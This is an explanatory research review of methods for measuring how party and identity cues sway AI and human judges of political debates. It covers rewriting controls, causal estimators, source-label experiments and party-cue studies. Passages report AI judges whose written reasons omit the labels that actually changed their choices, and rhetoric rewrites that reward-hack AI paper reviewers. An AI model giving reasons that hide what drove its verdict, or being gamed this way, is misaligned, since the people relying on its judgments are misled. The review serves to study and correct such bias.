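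A further test used 5,148 AI answers that people had rated for helpfulness, which a reward model should score highly. Both rewriting methods gave fairly steady estimates as the researchers made helpfulness more closely correlated with complexity, though the double rewrite was steadier. A single rewrite therefore isn't always badly wrong, but it failed most clearly when the rewriter fixed something that affected the reward model's score. AI debaters seldom misspell words, so cleaning their transcripts may cause fewer accidental improvements than cleaning a debate between people would.

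### Three estimates of the cue effect

Reber and colleagues note that their method extends to a model that compares two texts, which is closer to what a debate judge does. Here, the editing model removes the identity cues from the congestion charge transcript, then rewrites the cleaned version to put them back, producing a re-cued transcript. As a further control, the same model rewords the original once and leaves the cues in, producing a cue-keeping paraphrase. Suppose that 200 new Democrats and 200 new Republicans read each of these versions.

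| Share choosing debater A | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Gap above cleaned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 35% | 35 points | 18 points |
| Cue-keeping paraphrase | 68% | 38% | 30 points | 13 points |
| Re-cued | 67% | 39% | 28 points | 11 points |
| Cleaned | 62% | 45% | 17 points | |

The estimated cue effect is 18, 13 or 11 points, depending on which version the researcher compares with the cleaned one.

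The 18 points are the effect of everything the editor did, wanted or not.

The 13 points exclude the effect of rewording itself, because the model reworded both the paraphrase and the cleaned transcript once, and both should have its smoother grammar and usual sentence structures. The gap fell by 5 points between the original and the paraphrase, which was supposed to keep the cues, so those 5 points are an estimate of the effect of rewording. The estimate is good only if paraphrasing and cleaning change the text equally. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of AI judges, sets limits on word overlap and length for its rewrites and accepts only the pairs that pass its checks. Similar limits would keep a paraphrase from differing much more from the original than the cleaned version does.

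The paraphrase can also remove identity cues by accident. If the model turned debater B's "commuter tax" into a "charge", some of those 5 points come from losing an identity cue, and 13 is too low an estimate of the effect of identity. The editor's log lists the cues to check for in the paraphrase.

Content accidentally lost in cleaning could account for some of the 13 points, but not for any of the 11. Suppose the editor carelessly dropped B's figure of $2,000 a year. The paraphrase was made from the original, so it would still contain the figure, and comparing it with the cleaned transcript would count the loss as an effect of identity. The re-cued transcript was made from the cleaned one, so the figure would be missing from both and could not explain any difference between them.

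The weakness of restoring cues is that they may be fainter or stronger than the ones removed. Having readers guess each debater's party can help check this. If 95% identify A's party from the original transcript but only 88% from the re-cued one, the restored cues are probably too faint, which would make 11 points an underestimate. The 7-point difference between the original and re-cued gaps would then come partly from unintended edits and partly from identity cues that weren't fully restored.

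On these figures, the best estimate of the effect of the cues alone is 11 points, with 13 as a check. Most of the 18-point change still seems to be due to identity, but sampling error makes the evidence for this weaker than the evidence for the 18-point change itself. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 24 for the 11-point estimate and from about 0 to 26 for the 13-point estimate. The sample is too small to distinguish the two estimates. A study would need about 550 judges from each party for each version, or 4,400 for all four, to give evidence for an 11-point effect as strong as the panel gave for the 18-point change.

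AI judges make the extra versions much more affordable. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice.

### When the errors do not cancel

Double rewriting works only if removing cues and restoring them have the same side effects, which may well not be true for political text. A model rewriting text to sound neutral tends to hedge. In one of Feroz and Kunst's rewritten headlines, for example, a policy "could permit" discrimination. A model rewriting text to sound partisan may choose harsher verbs and drop qualifications. The cleaned transcript would then be more hedged and less forceful than the re-cued one.

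Suppose the party gap would be 20 points on the cleaned transcript without its hedging and 26 points on the re-cued transcript without its added force. The true cue effect would be 6 points. If the hedging narrows the first gap by 3 points, because neither side feels strongly about a hedged argument, and the added force widens the second by 2, the measured gaps are 17 and 28. The estimated cue effect is then 11 points, nearly twice the true effect.

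Judges can also respond unequally to gains and losses in force. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), AI models rewrote the rhetoric of scientific papers and then reviewed them. GPT-5.5 originally rated 50% of the papers worth at least a weak acceptance. That figure stayed at 50% when a rewrite made the rhetoric about novelty more negative, but rose to 61% when a rewrite made it more positive. Claude Sonnet 5's acceptance rate fell from 43% to 27% with the negative version. Researchers therefore can't simply subtract an artefact measured with one judge from another judge's results.

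Restoring an attribute can also make it stronger than it was in the original. One answer in Reber and colleagues' data, labelled as negative in sentiment, called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. When GPT-4o made the answer more positive and then negative again, bouillabaisse became "a disappointing example", and the score fell from about 0.100 for the original to 0.051. Reber and colleagues recommend using the method only where the attribute is clearly defined. A debate with one faint party cue may pose a similar problem, because a model told to make it sound partisan again could make it much more partisan than the original.

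The obvious safeguard is to give the model less freedom when it restores the cues. *RewardExplainer* (2026) ties each edit to short passages copied exactly from the text. Its editor must keep everything else, including errors and length, and may go beyond those passages only to keep the answer coherent. The log of a cleaned debate records what was removed and where, so someone could put "the Democrats on the council" and "our union halls" back without changing any other word of the cleaned transcript. Any hedging introduced by the cleaning would then be in both versions, and restoring the cues would add no forceful wording of its own. This method fails only where the editor had to rewrite a whole sentence to remove a cue.

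It is also possible to measure the side effects directly. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) includes requests for a "more cautious and conservative tone" among five ordinary reasons for rewriting text with an AI model. A debate researcher could make a cautious version that keeps every identity cue and compare it with the ordinary paraphrase. If the party gap is much smaller on the cautious version, hedging matters. (The word "conservative" had better come out of the instruction, since a model editing a political debate might take it as a request to change sides.)

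The vowel experiment suggests another check. A researcher with many debates could add typos to a random half of the originals before any editing. The estimated cue effect should be about the same in both halves, because typos are unrelated to party. If it is larger in the half with typos, the errors are not cancelling out.

Even errors that are equally common in both versions can bias the comparison if they affect verdicts more in one version. Someone who has just read the word "Democrats" may stop weighing the rest of the argument closely, while a judge of the cleaned transcript notices every hedge. The parts then don't simply add up, as the method assumes, and the 11 points would be correct for rewritten debates but not necessarily for the original. Vote shares also can't exceed 100%, so if 97% of Democrats already choose A, a cue can add at most three points. This limit matters less in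 the congestion charge debate because both parties' shares are far from 0% and 100%.

### Cues that travel with other features

Better editing cannot settle what should count as the cue. Some features of language usually appear together, so people who write "death tax" probably also use more moral language and angrier verbs. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, separate two effects that researchers often confuse. The natural effect of an attribute includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it. The isolated effect belongs to the attribute alone. To define it, they divide a text into the attribute and all the remaining language, c, and take

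isolated effect = average over c of [outcome with the attribute and c − outcome without the attribute and c].

Both sides of the comparison need the same mixture of remaining language. For example, funny film scripts tend to be optimistic too, so comparing them with unfunny ones would measure the combined effect of humour and optimism.

Because of this distinction, the two ways of restoring cues are useful for different questions. A model that is free to make a debate sound partisan again will also bring back some of the features that usually accompany the cues, so the result is closer to a natural effect and is relevant to whether a debater could win votes by learning a partisan voice. Putting back only the logged words comes closer to the isolated effect, which is relevant to whether judges react to the party name or the phrase itself. The two estimates could differ a good deal even if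 both are correct.

If the cleaned and re-cued versions still differ in hedging or length, a researcher might try to control for these differences statistically. This needs many debates, because in a single pair of transcripts the hedging or length changes together with the cues, and no calculation can separate their effects.

Controlling for too little leaves an estimate biased. Lin and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews. They simulated the counts of helpful votes from ten categories of words, so they knew the true effects. Their estimate for a category moved closer to the truth as they controlled for more of the others, from two up to all nine. They also used real Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs whose relative effect was known from a clinical trial. Almost all of those estimates had the right sign, but every confidence interval included zero.

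Controlling for too much causes a different failure. The most thorough way to control for wording is to use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces to summarise a text. But a good embedding also reflects whether the text contains the identity cues, so the cued transcripts all differ from the cleaned ones on the measures that were supposed to make them comparable.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, put a limit on how bad this gets. For each text, take the probability that it contains the attribute, given its embedding. Useful comparisons need texts for which this probability is not too close to 0 or 1. If the best possible classifier has error rate r, then

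share of texts with a probability between α and 1 − α ≤ r/α.

If a classifier is wrong about 1% of transcripts, at most 10% of them can have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The rest, at least 90%, have almost no transcripts to be compared with. In simulations, a full summary of the text left an average of 99.98% of documents outside this range.

They fixed this by deleting the words that define the attribute before computing the summary. For debates, these would be the party names and partisan phrases. The share outside the range fell to 1.7%. With a true effect of 0.5, the bias of one standard estimator fell from about 0.09 to below 0.01. They also tried erasing everything in the summary that predicted the attribute. This did no better than making no correction, because it also erased the features that accompany the attribute, which they needed to control for.

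Researchers applied a version of the method to hedging in 8,000 consumer complaints to an American financial regulator. In the raw data, companies were 3.3 percentage points less likely to answer hedged complaints on time. After the correction, the difference was 0.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Most of the raw difference may have come from the complaints' subject matter rather than the hedging.

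Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, varied texts by adjusting features inside a language model while it wrote. That might sound more precise than giving it instructions, but they warn that this kind of steering "is rarely 'surgical'" and will probably disturb related features. Their materials included political advertisements and Reddit comments about out-groups, which are quite close to the language of identity cues. They subtracted from each embedding whatever the steered feature could predict and controlled for what remained. Under their assumptions, the remaining bias is at most

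2 × L × δ,

where L is how strongly the outcome responds to other features of the text and δ is how much those features still differ after the correction. For example, suppose only hedging still differs, by at most one hedge per 100 words, and each such hedge changes A's vote share by at most 2 points. The estimated effect on A's share could then be wrong by up to 4 points.

The correction greatly reduced the bias in their simulations. However, they generated the simulated outcomes from the same corrected embeddings that the method controls for, so the test was easier than one with real judges would be. Nobody has measured L for voters reading political debates. A researcher would probably do better to make the two versions more alike first, and use these corrections for the differences that remain.

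### What judges assume when a cue is missing

Even an edit that changed only the cue would leave a problem, because people use what they read to guess at what they haven't read. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) studied this in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. They asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support attacking an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and the others that it was not. This was meant to isolate the effect of democracy.

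The researchers also asked about facts that the scenario had left out, such as the country's region, wealth and religion. They asked about the situation ten years earlier, so that respondents would not treat the answers as results of the present government. The two versions of the scenario were not information equivalent, which would require them to lead readers to the same beliefs about everything except the attribute under study. The groups differed on all ten background questions, in the direction that real-world patterns would predict. People who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a richer, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States. Any of these beliefs could make someone reluctant to attack it.

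The congestion charge transcripts have the same problem. A judge who reads that "the Democrats on the council" support the charge may also conclude that the mayor backs it, or that the $60 million will go to buses. A Republican judge may expect further taxes on drivers to follow. The 11-point cue effect includes these guesses about the policy as well as any party loyalty, and the change in verdicts alone can't separate the two.

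Judges also guess a missing party. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, recruited about 4,500 people for experiments on hypothetical candidates for mayor. One group saw candidates with no party listed and guessed each one's party. They guessed that 70% of the Black candidates, 30% of the white candidates and 75% of the candidates who had worked as educators were Democrats. Race affected the choice of candidate largely through these guesses, which helped non-white candidates with Democratic voters and hurt them with Republicans.

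Judges who read a cleaned debate about bus riders and union members may still infer that A is on the Democratic side and vote accordingly. The cue effect is then the difference between being told a party and guessing it. If nearly everyone guesses correctly, removing the label changes few verdicts, even among judges who vote entirely by party. A small change in verdicts is reassuring only if readers of the cleaned transcript also find it hard to tell which party each side belongs to.

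For the same reason, the 28-point re-cued party gap can't be split into 11 points from identity and 17 from substance. Some of the 17 may come from guessed identity. Aklin and colleagues warn against a similar subtraction. In their study, the effect of a candidate's political experience changed when voters could see the party, which might suggest that voters had been using experience to guess the party. But when the researchers measured this directly, they found that such guesses explained hardly any of the effect.

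Researchers have tried several ways to stop readers from drawing such conclusions. Dafoe and colleagues told some respondents that the situation was general and not about any specific country in the news. This didn't change what they assumed, so a similar instruction to debate judges probably won't help much.

Stating the missing facts worked better, but only for those facts and closely related ones. When the scenario specified the country's alliances and trade, respondents' beliefs about these became more alike, but their beliefs about its region and religion still differed. Both versions of the congestion charge debate could include where the traffic forecast came from and how the law protects the bus money. The judges could still guess about everything else, and adding dozens of facts would make it a different debate from the one whose verdict was in doubt.

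Writing chance into the story worked best. In this version the country had been a fragile democracy, and an officer had shot its president. Some respondents read that the president survived and democracy continued, and others that he died and the army took over. Since luck decided the outcome, readers could infer little about the country's religion or trade from whether it was a democracy, and most of the differences in background beliefs became much smaller.

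For the congestion charge, both versions could explain that Democratic and Republican councillors had issued identical statements in favour, and that a coin toss decided which statement A would quote. Judges could then infer nothing about the policy from the party name, and any effect it still had would be much closer to pure loyalty. But judges would also know that both parties support the charge, which might remove most of the reason to vote by party. Dafoe and colleagues faced the same limitation, because their story fits a country prone to coups much better than it fits Belgium. The story might also have created sympathy for a wounded president, so they wrote another version in which the target was a dictator whose death brought democracy, and the result was similar.

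Their conclusion held even with the extra care. Americans were less willing to attack a democracy in all three kinds of scenario, and the estimate was slightly larger in the version with the shooting. So different background beliefs give an estimate another possible explanation, which the researcher should measure, but they do not prove that the estimate is wrong.

For a debate, this takes only a few extra questions. People in a separate group could each read either the cleaned or the re-cued transcript and, without voting, say whether they think the charge includes a discount for poorer drivers, or whether the council's past traffic forecasts were accurate. Neither transcript contains the answers. If readers of the two versions give similar answers, loyalty becomes a more likely explanation for the 11 points. If Republicans who read the re-cued version trust the council's forecasts much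 less than Republicans who read the cleaned one, part of the effect probably comes from what the party name led them to believe about the evidence.

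## Experiments that change only the source label shown to AI judges

A researcher can avoid the rewrite artefact by changing only the argument's stated source. In the congestion charge debate, A's turn could begin "The Democrats on the council have this right" for some judges and "The Republicans on the council have this right" for others, with every other word the same. Any difference in the verdicts, beyond the usual noise of repeated judging, comes from the label. The editor can't lose a claim or add a hedge by accident, so the researcher needs no paraphrase control or second rewrite. This is the cleanest design available, although a label can still lead judges to guess at other facts, as "democracy" did in the experiments by Dafoe and colleagues.

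### The same statement under ten labels

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, used this design with four AI models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral). Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, health care and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition hid the source. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed AI model, or to one of the four models by name.

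With the source hidden, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. It fell for all four judges when the label attributed the statement to "a person from China". Across all statements the drops were modest, and the largest was 6.2 points, for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2 and only 2.6 for o3-mini.

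In the most striking case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal public health care was 95% for "a person" and 0% for "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the proposal did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models treat people as likely to share their government's position and mark down statements that don't fit it. That explains these cases better than a general hostility to Chinese authors would, and DeepSeek's agreement with statements on the war in Gaza was slightly higher under the Chinese label.

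The 85% rating was for a statement attributed to "a person", not one with its source hidden. With the source hidden, DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok 2's statements on Taiwan was 56%, so the Chinese label probably lowered the rating of a typical statement by less than 85 points. The models also rated how much they agreed with a statement, which is different from deciding which of two debaters argued better. A 0% rating for a coherent paragraph is hard to interpret as a judgment of its reasoning.

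The choice of baseline matters because adding any label, even "a person", can move a rating a little. Three of the four models agreed most when they saw no source, while the fourth, o3-mini, agreed least. A researcher who compares "the Democrats on the council" with no attribution will therefore measure the effect of having a source along with the effect of the party. The University of Zurich's news release *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* still gives sensible advice to people who use AI to evaluate texts. It recommends asking the same question once with the source and once without.

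### What newer judges do with political labels

Those four models are now old, but studies from 2026 still find label effects in much newer judges. These studies suggest that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the labeled text.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with source labels similar to those in a political debate. It used six fixed texts arguing opposite sides of American AI policy, Germany's constitutional limit on government debt (the "debt brake") and Swiss nuclear energy. AI judges rated the strength of each argument from 0 to 1 under different political sources, with a separate request for each rating. These are the average ratings that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the two American texts. CODEPINK is a left-wing anti-war group.

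| | From CODEPINK | From College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The College Republicans label raises the rating of one argument by 0.28 and lowers the rating of the other by 0.02. The difference between those two effects, about 0.30, must come from the pairing of source and argument, because a general preference for College Republicans would raise both arguments' ratings equally, and a weaker national-security text would be rated lower by the same amount under both labels. Loi thinks the most likely explanation, which also fits the Taiwan case, is that the judge doubts an anti-war group would make a national-security argument and so rates the argument lower. He doesn't consider this proved, since the organisations also differ in how well known and how expert they are.

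Newer models did not consistently show smaller pairing effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol each showed an effect above 0.05 on at least one German and one Swiss comparison, while the much older GPT-4o stayed below 0.05 on every comparison.

This creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to swap party names in a debate. Changing "Democrats" to "Republicans" in A's turn changes the party, but it also turns an expected endorsement into a surprising one. A judge might mark A down because the endorsement seems implausible, or mark A up because it seems costly. In an earlier exploratory audit by Loi, Claude Sonnet 4 did the second. Its rating of an argument for loosening the debt brake rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument came from Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for fiscal conservatism. The model reasoned that the economic case must be strong to overcome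 his usual views. (The audit asked for several ratings in one conversation, so the order of the questions may also have mattered.)

That reasoning is not obviously a mistake. Loi argues that when a listener can't check a claim, who makes it and what the speaker stands to lose by making it are relevant evidence. A judge who ignores every source discards this evidence. He objects to judges that mix up separate questions: whether the source would really say this, how far to trust the source, and whether the argument is any good. By that standard, a judge could reasonably give more weight to the 15% traffic forecast because a sceptical Republican councillor accepts it, but calling A's reasoning weaker because a Democrat repeated it would be much harder to defend.

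### Small averages and large effects on single texts

The dependence on the text also appears with nonpolitical labels. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, gave three recent models four documents he had written and asked them to mark the quality of the writing out of ten. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Sergey", "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_Claude". Each model marked each document 152 times under each of six names.

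The average effects were small, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored an exam answer 0.24 points higher under the name "Chen" than under "Sergey", and a book extract 0.35 points lower. Over all four documents, "Chen" scored only about 0.05 points lower. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own family's name than under its rivals' names, and the book extract 0.56 points lower.

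Four documents are very few, so Popov repeated the experiment on 90 texts written by AI models. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only about 18% of the variation due to labels was consistent from text to text. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, the figure was about 63%. Researchers who average over many debates could therefore find almost no label effect even though labels had moved individual verdicts in both directions, so they should also report the results for each debate.

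The way a label reaches the judge may also matter. In a small side test, a Claude label raised the mark Claude gave the exam answer by about 0.7 when the filename was part of the prompt, but lowered it by about 0.3 when Claude opened an uploaded file. Other parts of the setup also differed between these runs, so this is only weak evidence. Still, researchers should put the label in the same place in every version.

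Not every study finds that source labels sway AI judges. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three AI models to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a false dilemma. Labels credited the comments to a human, an AI model or both, and some comments had no label. People rated the fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 on average when the label said a human had written them, compared with 2.53 for an AI author and 2.40 for no label. Ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed fairly stable, with no reliable difference between any two labels.

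The task may explain much of this. A reader can find a false dilemma in the text without knowing anything about the author, and Nahar and colleagues deliberately chose politically neutral topics. Whether a $9 charge is fair to an electrician has a much less definite answer, so the source has more room to influence the judgment. The Nahar result is a good reason not to assume that labels sway an AI judge as much as they sway a person, but it is weak evidence about the effect of party names.

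### Removing "self" and "peer" labels from a debate

AI models also react to being told that a text is their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, most of them from 2026. To keep writing style from affecting the results, they had each model choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored one another's selections on a seven-point scale. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model", regardless of which model had made it. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own selection" label. Without labels, the judges showed no reliable preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness.

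Multi-agent debate, one kind of AI debate, normally uses labels like these. Several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote decides the final answer. There is no separate judge, so each model is both a debater and a judge. The prompts usually tell each model which earlier answer was its own and which came from a peer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed those labels, a method they call response anonymisation.

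They start with cases in which a model and its peer disagree. Conformity is how often the model then adopts the peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it repeats its own. A model might conform because it already half-believed the peer's answer, or because it defers to anything labelled "peer". To separate these, they treat each answer as evidence that adds to the model's existing beliefs, with a weight that depends on whose answer it is. This gives

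conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight on peer − weight on self)] / total belief after the update.

The first difference is the belief term and the second is the identity term. Suppose a model starts with 3 units of belief in its own answer and 2 in the peer's, then counts its own earlier answer as 1 unit of evidence and the peer's as 4. The total is 10, so it adopts the peer's answer with probability (2 + 4)/10, or 60%, and repeats its own with probability (3 + 1)/10, or 40%, even though it started with more belief in its own. The gap of 0.2 between these probabilities is the sum of −0.1 from belief and +0.3 from identity.

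Without labels, the model has no basis for weighting the two answers differently, so the identity term should be zero, leaving only the −0.1. Choi and colleagues therefore define the Identity Bias Coefficient as the gap with labels minus the gap without them, which in the example is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. The coefficient is positive when the model gives extra weight to its peer's answer and negative when it gives extra weight to its own.

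The effect was largest for Qwen-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on medical exam questions. With labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 0.024. The coefficient is the difference between the two gaps, 0.584. The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, so deferring to the peer was much more common than favouring oneself. On the medical questions, removing the labels also reduced the rate at which Qwen-32B abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, but reduced the rate at which it corrected a wrong answer by only 14.9%.

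This is good evidence that removing a few words can change how AI models respond to an argument. But the labels were "self" and "peer", which aren't political. The peers were also copies of the same model, so on average neither answer should be more believable, and the gap without labels should be close to zero. We can't assume the same balance in the congestion charge debate. If a judge still prefers B after the party names are removed, B may have the better case, so we can't tell from the verdict on the cleaned transcript alone whether any bias remains.

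### Separating labels from a second look

Choi and colleagues compared models that were revising their answers in both conditions, so any effect of simply thinking again should largely cancel. Comparing verdicts before and after a debate doesn't cancel that effect. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how much difference this makes.

Seven AI judges first voted independently on whether pieces of code were correct, which Shu could check by running the code. In the debate condition, each judge then saw the other six judges' verdicts and short extracts from their reasons, without names and in random order, and voted again. Three control conditions replaced what the judges saw before the second vote. The table covers the 280 pieces of code with usable verdicts in every condition.

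| What the judges saw before voting | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First vote: the code only | 43.2% |
| Second vote: a request to look again carefully, with no peers | 83.6% |
| Second vote: random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Second vote: the real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| Second vote: the real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Asking the judges to take another careful look, without showing them anything from their peers, produced about 80% of the rise in agreement. Showing them their peers' real verdicts added 6 points, and including the peers' reasons added another 4.3. The extra agreement did not make the judges noticeably more accurate. In a longer run of the same debate, unanimity rose by 60 points over three rounds, while accuracy rose by less than one point.

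Random verdicts produced less agreement than no verdicts, but when judges changed their votes after seeing them, they moved towards the random majority about 90% of the time. The share of votes that changed was similar in all four second rounds, between 10.4% and 11.8%, so counting flips without their direction would have missed the labels' effect. The same could happen when a party label is removed from a debate, which is another reason to count flips in each direction separately.

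These labels were anonymous verdicts and the questions were about code, but the controls are still useful for political debates. If a researcher shows an AI judge the original transcript and then asks it to reconsider without the party names, some verdicts will change just because the judge was asked to reconsider, so a second group of judges should reconsider with the names left in. Judging an unchanged transcript twice, as in the earlier noise check, doesn't replace this control, because it repeats the same prompt without asking the judge to reconsider.

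### Whether judges mention the label

A judge's explanation is a poor guide to whether a source label affected its choice, so reading explanations is not a reliable substitute for swapping the labels. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between pairs of answers and give a short reason. The researchers added a line after the answers, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author", and swapped the labels between the two answers. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the label dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, but 42% of the time with the dates reversed. Neither model mentioned a label in any of its reasons, and both wrote about clarity and completeness instead.

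A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), found more varied results. It tested six judges with labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education as well as the source and date. It measured how much swapping the labels changed how often the judges chose the first answer, and how often their reasons mentioned the label. These are some of the results for two open models.

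| Judge and label | Task | Shift in choices | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, human or AI author | Creative writing | 45 points | 1.5% |
| Qwen3, educated or uneducated author | Creative writing | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3, Black or white author | Factual answers | 3 points | 46% |

The first two rows show large effects that the judges seldom mention in their reasons. In the third, the judge mentions ethnicity in nearly half its reasons, but its choices hardly change. So the stated reasons don't reliably show whether a label influenced a choice. On average, the labels changed choices more in creative writing than on factual questions, and the judges mentioned them less. This is discouraging for political debates, which, like creative writing, have no answer key.

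The output format may have contributed to the silence. The instructions listed the choice before the reason, so a model that followed them gave its reason only after choosing. Models that reason at length first may reveal more. DeepSeek's visible reasoning about Taiwan moved between the quality of the argument and the official Chinese position. In Loi's audit, Claude Sonnet 4 said that a text was "somewhat inconsistent" with a party's usual stance when it lowered a rating. Perhaps models cite political sources more readily because a party's position can sound like a respectable reason. But these are selected examples, and nobody appears to have measured how often AI judges of political arguments mention the party when it has changed their verdict.

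### Identity that stays in the wording

Changing only the label leaves every other identity cue in place. Even if A now credits the Republicans on the council, A still talks about "families like ours" and other people's exhaust, and B still attacks a "commuter tax". Most judges could probably guess the sides without any party name, so neither a small label effect nor a small change after cleaning shows that they ignore identity.

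AI models respond to political wording even without a source label. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) varied contested terms in questions to ten models, using one side's vocabulary and then the other's. The models' answers moved towards the side whose terms the question used, by similar amounts in Australia, Britain and the United States. The shift was larger in multiple-choice answers than in free text. Some of the shift may be a response to meaning, since a loaded term often contains a claim of its own, but a test that changes only source names would miss all of it.

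In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, every model chose from the same 200 sentences, so none had a writing style to recognise. A simple classifier using only the selections still identified which of the ten models had made each one 50.7% of the time, five times the rate expected by chance. A debater's choice of points can also be a clue to identity. If an editor replaced every partisan phrase in the congestion charge debate, B's decision to talk about union members and electricians would still suggest something about B's politics. However, the judges in Chae and colleagues' experiment did not favour their own selections when the labels were hidden, so a cue that a classifier can detect does not necessarily affect the verdict.

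## Experiments that show people party labels alongside arguments

People also respond to party names, and political scientists have studied this for decades. In a typical experiment, they tell people where a party or its leader stands on a policy, which they call a party cue, and then ask whether those people support the policy. A debate judge decides who argued better, which is a slightly different question, but on a subject like the congestion charge many judges will probably favour the side they agree with.

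### When the party outweighs the policy

In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) gave 79 students with strong liberal or conservative views an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. Some read about a generous plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added food stamps, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. Others read about a stringent plan that paid $250 a month and ended after 18 months. The report also said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. The students then rated their own support for the plan from 1 to 7.

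| Average support | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Generous plan, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent plan, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous plan, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent plan, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals supported the stringent plan when Democrats backed it, and conservatives supported the generous plan when Republicans did. Liberals rated the generous plan 2.84 points higher than conservatives did when Democrats backed it, but 2.38 points lower when Republicans backed it.

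Cohen's conclusion that the plan's content lost all its persuasive effect once students knew where the parties stood seems too strong. When Republicans backed the plan, both liberals and conservatives rated the generous version more than a point higher than the stringent one, so they must have paid attention to the details. Perhaps they were more impressed when a party supported something it would normally oppose, much as Claude Sonnet 4 was by Christian Lindner's argument for loosening the debt brake.

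In a second study, with 54 liberals, some groups read the plan without a party cue. These groups preferred the generous plan, rating it 4.75 against 3.31 for the stringent one. Among those who saw a cue, the stringent plan with Democratic support scored 5.00 and the generous plan with Republican support scored 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as the rest.

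Cohen had also added quotations from politicians to these reports to make the party cue more convincing. A Democrat praised the plan in one version and called it a "band-aid effort" in another, so some of the effect could come from the reasons in the quotations rather than from the party. To check this, he had 29 more liberals read about the generous plan with no quotations. Average support was 5.20 without a party cue and 4.07 when the report gave figures showing that Democrats opposed the plan, so the party's position had an effect even without the quotations. The drop of 1.13 points is smaller than the 1.55 points in the second study, but with so few students, the difference is only weak evidence that the quotations mattered.

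In a third study, Cohen tested whether people follow their party because they stop reading once they know its position. He had 31 conservatives read about both plans side by side. Those who saw party cues again followed their party, but they reported reading as closely as the others and remembered about as many details (9.8 compared with 10.1). A judge who can recall everything in a transcript may still have voted by party.

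Cohen's participants were a small number of students, but later experiments with larger samples also find that people move towards their own party's position. *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* reports four preregistered experiments, each with more than 1,200 people. Conservatives followed cues more than liberals in the experiment that used a convenience sample, but the two groups responded mostly alike in the other three. A researcher who finds that only Republican judges change their verdicts when identity cues are removed should check how the study recruited them before drawing conclusions about Republicans.

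### What happens when people know more about the policy

Every student in Cohen's first study read a detailed report, so the study can't show what happens as the amount of detail changes. John Bullock tested this in 2011 by randomly varying both the party cue and the amount of information about the policy. The party cue had less influence on people who had more information, according to Bergan, Carnahan and Virtue (2023) in *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues*. Ferrari (2026) notes in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?* that Bullock's participants still followed their party when they had plenty of information, but also took the information into account.

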